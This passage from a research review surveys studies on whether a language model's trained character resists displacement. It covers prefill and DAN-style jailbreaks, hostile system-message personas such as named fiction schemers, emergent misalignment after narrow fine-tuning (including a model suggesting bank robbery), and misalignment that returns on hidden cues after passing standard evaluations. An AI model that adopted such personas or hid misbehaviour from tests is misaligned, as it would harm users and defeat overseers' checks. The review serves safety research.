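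The role seems to matter more when the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where these attacks succeeded 42.64% of the time after neutral refusal training and 16.54% after role training. Pang and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer, so it offers little protection against these attacks. A character with reasons for refusing can still refuse after the opening.

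One test set wraps harmful questions in DAN-style jailbreak templates. Training the role into the model reduced the attack success rate on this set from 66.58% to 13.68% in Llama, but only from 70.34% to 48.38% in LRC-4B.

The Llama model was a base model, so it had no assistant persona for the new role to replace. The method worked less well on finished assistants, which are the usual starting point for someone who wants a trusted persona. In Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, attacks with a forced opening succeeded 22.50% of the time before role training and 28.58% afterwards. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, role training improved on the original model, but plain refusal training gave better protection against ordinary attacks. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role has to overwrite an existing character, which is harder than learning a role from scratch. If so, the default persona is hard to replace even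 when the new character is better.

### Offering a morally trained model a rival character

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a rival character can displace trained values. The models first played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They received the game's payoff plus a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the quality of their moral reasoning. Singh then put hostile personas in the system messages and recorded the models' decisions in situations unrelated to the game.

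The decisions came from 30 short stories, each with four options. In one, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child and can't pay, while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Singh's group rated every option from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, including harm, deception and selfishness. A model's ethical score is the average rating of the options it chose, so a lower score is better. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 27B.

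| Persona in the system message | Untrained model | Morally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Realist who puts outcomes above principles | 0.212 | 0.047 |
| Eminent expert who dismisses moral intuition | 0.229 | 0.040 |
| False notice that ethics are switched off | 0.201 | 0.053 |
| Sage who considers ordinary morality harmful | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Named schemer from *Game of Thrones* | 0.265 | 0.125 |

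On average, the hostile personas worsened the untrained model's score by 0.162 and the trained model's by 0.031. This is better evidence about values than refusal counts, because the model had to choose between courses of action. The personas were in the system message, which carries more authority than a chat message, so a pupil who typed the same description into a chat would probably have less effect.

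The fictional character accounts for three-fifths of the worsening that remained. Training removed about 90% of the effect of the other four personas but only 57% of his. A trained model playing him would serve the wealthy customer, reasoning that the rich are a source of power. An unnamed fictional schemer had much less effect, leaving the trained model at 0.045, while Cersei Lannister, a ruthless queen from the same series, took it to 0.175. Singh suggests that a name gives the model a firmer identity to maintain. A name also brings in everything in the training data about the character, which is more than a few sentences can provide about an invented one. By this reasoning, a trained model should resist Vera more easily than a villain who is the subject of thousands of pages of fan discussion.

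Singh also copied part of the trained model's robustness into the untrained one by steering it along a single direction. Steering reproduced 83% of training's benefit on average, but only 29% of its benefit against the fictional character. This general push towards good behaviour helped least against role-play, as did the strengthened refusals that Bosco and Srinivasan tested.

### What produced the protection

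Almost any further training might make a model less responsive to personas, so Singh ran a larger experiment with a control. It used 205 stories and five training runs, and a quarter of the training episodes included a hostile persona. The control models received random rewards over the same range as the moral reasoning scores. Personas lowered the untrained model's score by 0.175, the control models' by 0.168, and the score of the models rewarded for moral reasoning by 0.030. Practice with hostile personas therefore gave little or no protection without a meaningful reward.

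Another version of the training, which rewarded moral moves in the game instead of moral reasoning, complicates the explanation. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so this reward was available in only 10 of 3,040 attempts. Yet personas worsened this model's score by just 0.045. Singh proposes that rare rewards can still push training in a useful direction, but acknowledges that a rare reward with no moral content might have had the same effect.

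The training that protected Gemma also lowered its accuracy on ETHICS, a set of simple questions about whether an action is wrong or an excuse reasonable, from 78.0% to 66.5%. The trained model gave clear answers, but more of them were incorrect. This suggests that the moral training may have taught it something narrower than good judgement. It may now give less weight to its system message, which would protect it from hostile personas but also make it bad at playing other characters. The scores can't rule this out because all five personas were hostile, but the fictional character's influence shows that the model didn't ignore its system message completely.

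Results were weaker in smaller models. In Gemma 2 9B, average worsening fell from 0.180 to 0.061, but the trained model reached 0.288 with the fictional character, worse than the untrained model's 0.246. In Llama 3.1 8B, average worsening fell from 0.046 to 0.027, a difference too small to be reliable with 30 stories. Nobody had checked Claude's scores for moral reasoning against human judgement, so the models may have learned only to produce reasoning that Claude scores highly. The ratings of the options came from a single research group, which is a bigger problem for judging how ethical any one model is than for comparing models.

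A developer could also try to make the rival characters unavailable. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B not to express certain undesirable personas, then had an attacking model try five times per question to bring them back. On a suppression score out of 100, the evil persona stayed at 91.5 and the impolite one at 100, while the sycophantic persona fell from 99.5 to 75.5. Sycophancy may be hard to remove because it is so similar to ordinary helpfulness. The approach can only deal with characters the developer thought of beforehand, and new fiction adds more scheming characters every year.

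### Resisting a character and playing one well

A model that cannot be moved from its trained persona might be useless for fiction, training simulations or any other product that needs a different voice. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a trade-off between stability and role-play in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and rewards the model only if it is correct. A judge compared two models solving maths problems while playing a kindergartener. It rated the small Llama 3.1 8B more childlike in 50.2% of pairs, and Qwen3 32B, which had received this kind of training, in 33.0%.

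They explain this with a formula for how the training changes the model's style:

new weight of a style ∝ old weight × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)·μ]

Here μ is the probability of solving the problem in that style, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.5, the expression in brackets is about 7.4 for a style that always finds the right answer, 4.2 for one that succeeds half the time and 1 for one that never does. The reward doesn't depend on style, but it still favours styles that go with correct answers. Training therefore favours answering as a competent adult over convincingly playing a five-year-old who can't do long division, even when the prompt asks for the child.

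Oh and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with a random persona in each prompt, again rewarding only correct answers. They measured stability by dividing the model's accuracy with its worst persona by its accuracy with its best. The original model solved between 28.6% and 46.0% of a harder set of problems, depending on the persona, for a stability of about 0.62.

| Training | Accuracy with the worst persona | Stability | Role-play consistency |
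|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Maths rewards, no personas | 34.0% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Maths rewards, mixed personas | 41.0% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Training with ordinary maths rewards made the model steadier but slightly worse at role-play. Adding personas to the training improved both its steadiness and its role-play, so a model can resist a persona's bad effects without getting worse at playing it. The model apparently learned to keep its arithmetic ability while changing its voice.

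Stability here means maths accuracy, which is much easier to define than a set of values. A model should give the same answer to a sum whether it plays a carpenter or a kindergartener, but to play Vera faithfully it has to make different choices than it would as an honest buyer. The analogous training for values would reward a model for speaking as any character it is given while keeping its decisions within certain limits. Activation capping had a similar effect on Qwen when it played the information broker. Singh's larger experiment combined hostile personas with a moral reward, but didn't measure how well the resulting model could play a character.

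### Training a character in from the start

Before post-training begins, a model has already learned to write as a vast number of other people. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to introduce the assistant's character earlier by inserting short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a pre-training corpus. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text. In each one, the same character commented on the document in light of a written constitution, a list of values and rules. Post-training then used replies in that character so that the model would connect it with its role as assistant.

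The researchers compared models trained on the reflections throughout pre-training with models trained on them only near the end. In one test, models chose between two courses of action in moral dilemmas. With 1.7 billion parameters, the early-trained model preferred the misaligned action less often than the late-trained one, by about 4 percentage points. With 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text, the gap was 19 points. On hard questions about the constitution, the early-trained model's lead grew from 7 points at the smaller scale to 14 at the larger. The early-trained models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

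Early training gave no such advantage against jailbreaks. Both versions resisted them better than models without reflections, and the late version did as well as the early one or slightly better. Values and refusals again responded differently when Minder and colleagues changed the label that marks the assistant's turn in the finished models and, separately, removed the direction in the activations associated with refusal. Either change broke the refusals of every model. Changing the label hardly affected the models' choices in dilemmas, and the early models kept their lead on dilemmas even without the refusal direction.

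That is the best evidence so far that a character's values can persist after it stops refusing. A persona could therefore keep most of its judgement after a successful jailbreak, and this wouldn't show up in a harmful-response rate. But the models were small, and the researchers inferred choices from the probability that a model assigned to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Changing a label is also a much weaker way to replace the trained character than assigning the role of a scheming courtier, and nobody has repeated Singh's test on these models.

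The early character helped only when post-training matched it. With standard post-training replies, the advantage in the dilemmas shrank, presumably because the model had learned the values as belonging to someone other than the assistant. When the replies matched the character, some values carried over without further teaching. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article 21% as often as before, on average, while a model without the reflections never cited it.

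### Displacement by further training

A user can't change a model's parameters by typing, but further training can. Companies sell fine-tuning as a service, anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and developers keep training their own models after the character is in place. Even training on harmless material can weaken a character. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Starting the character training early gave no clear protection against this. The models' choices in dilemmas also got worse, though models with early character training still made better choices than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% and restored most of the values.

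Some narrow training does more than erode the default persona. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank.

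The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Danilov and colleagues used on Gemma, to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. The most important feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks that assign a character. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes named such characters, including DAN, in their written reasoning. Role-play prompts and bad training data therefore seem to bring out some of the same characters.

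This fits the idea that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text and that fine-tuning changes which of them it uses. If the only evidence about an assistant is that it keeps giving harmful advice about brakes, a malicious character explains this better than a kind one who is wrong only about brakes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. Between 16.67% and 35.00% of the answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good answers.

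Harmful training strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features related to refusal, empathy and being an assistant. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for claiming the role of assistant in the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned answers fell from 22.92% to 1.67%. The default persona had evidently not disappeared, and since it still gave most of the answers before this intervention, the training had only partly displaced it.

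Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning on insecure code does more than change the model's character. They had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times each. After the fine-tuning, the models gave cruder answers in every role. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models also contradicted themselves more when repeating a question as the same person, and the measure of consistency fell by 75% on average. If fine-tuning had only made a villain the default character, the other characters should have stayed much the same.

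Fine-tuning on secure code also damaged the characters, although GPT-4o's ordinary answers stayed as well aligned as before. Consistency fell by 60%, and GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose to 48%. Code examples don't teach a model about character, so fine-tuning on good examples of a persona might do less damage. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model to play a careful researcher should check whether the character gives the same opinion when asked again.

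### How lasting the reversal is

Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples can reverse much of a model's emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers on their main test were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice recovered its general character but was more likely to keep writing insecure code, and some misbehaviour remained on a wider set of tests.

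Quick recovery could mean that the default persona is more firmly established than its replacement, and the tendency of models in character to drift back towards it suggests the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on this. It also found nearly instant recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad training responses. With the lengths matched, the models switched between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. This suggests that a model takes on whichever character its most recent training favours. These findings don't refute the OpenAI result, which used other data and a much larger model, but they weaken the case that models have a special tendency to return to good behaviour.

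The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning, which makes restricted changes to a model, brought out a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not. When they steered activations away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning of a smaller model on different data, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. Each condition had only one training run, but the result suggests that pushing a model away from a bad character during training may not keep that character out.

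Ordinary tests can also miss an incomplete recovery. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations after the bad training, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request. After each remedy, models could pass standard evaluations but still show the full range of misaligned behaviour when the context contained a suitable cue. With inoculation prompting, the cue could be a harmless system prompt or even one that asked for the opposite behaviour.

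Suppose the research group's statistician persona picks up bad habits from a careless round of fine-tuning. The group retrains it on good reviews, asks it some general questions and gets sound answers. The model could still go back to careless reviewing when it receives a file that looks like the earlier training data, and the group is likely to send it such files. A useful check has to include contexts that resemble that data, though nobody can list all the possible cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help in choosing which cues to test. The prompts that most strongly revived suppressed behaviour were those that put the model's activations in a state close to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. This similarity predicted a cue's strength better than any similarity in wording.
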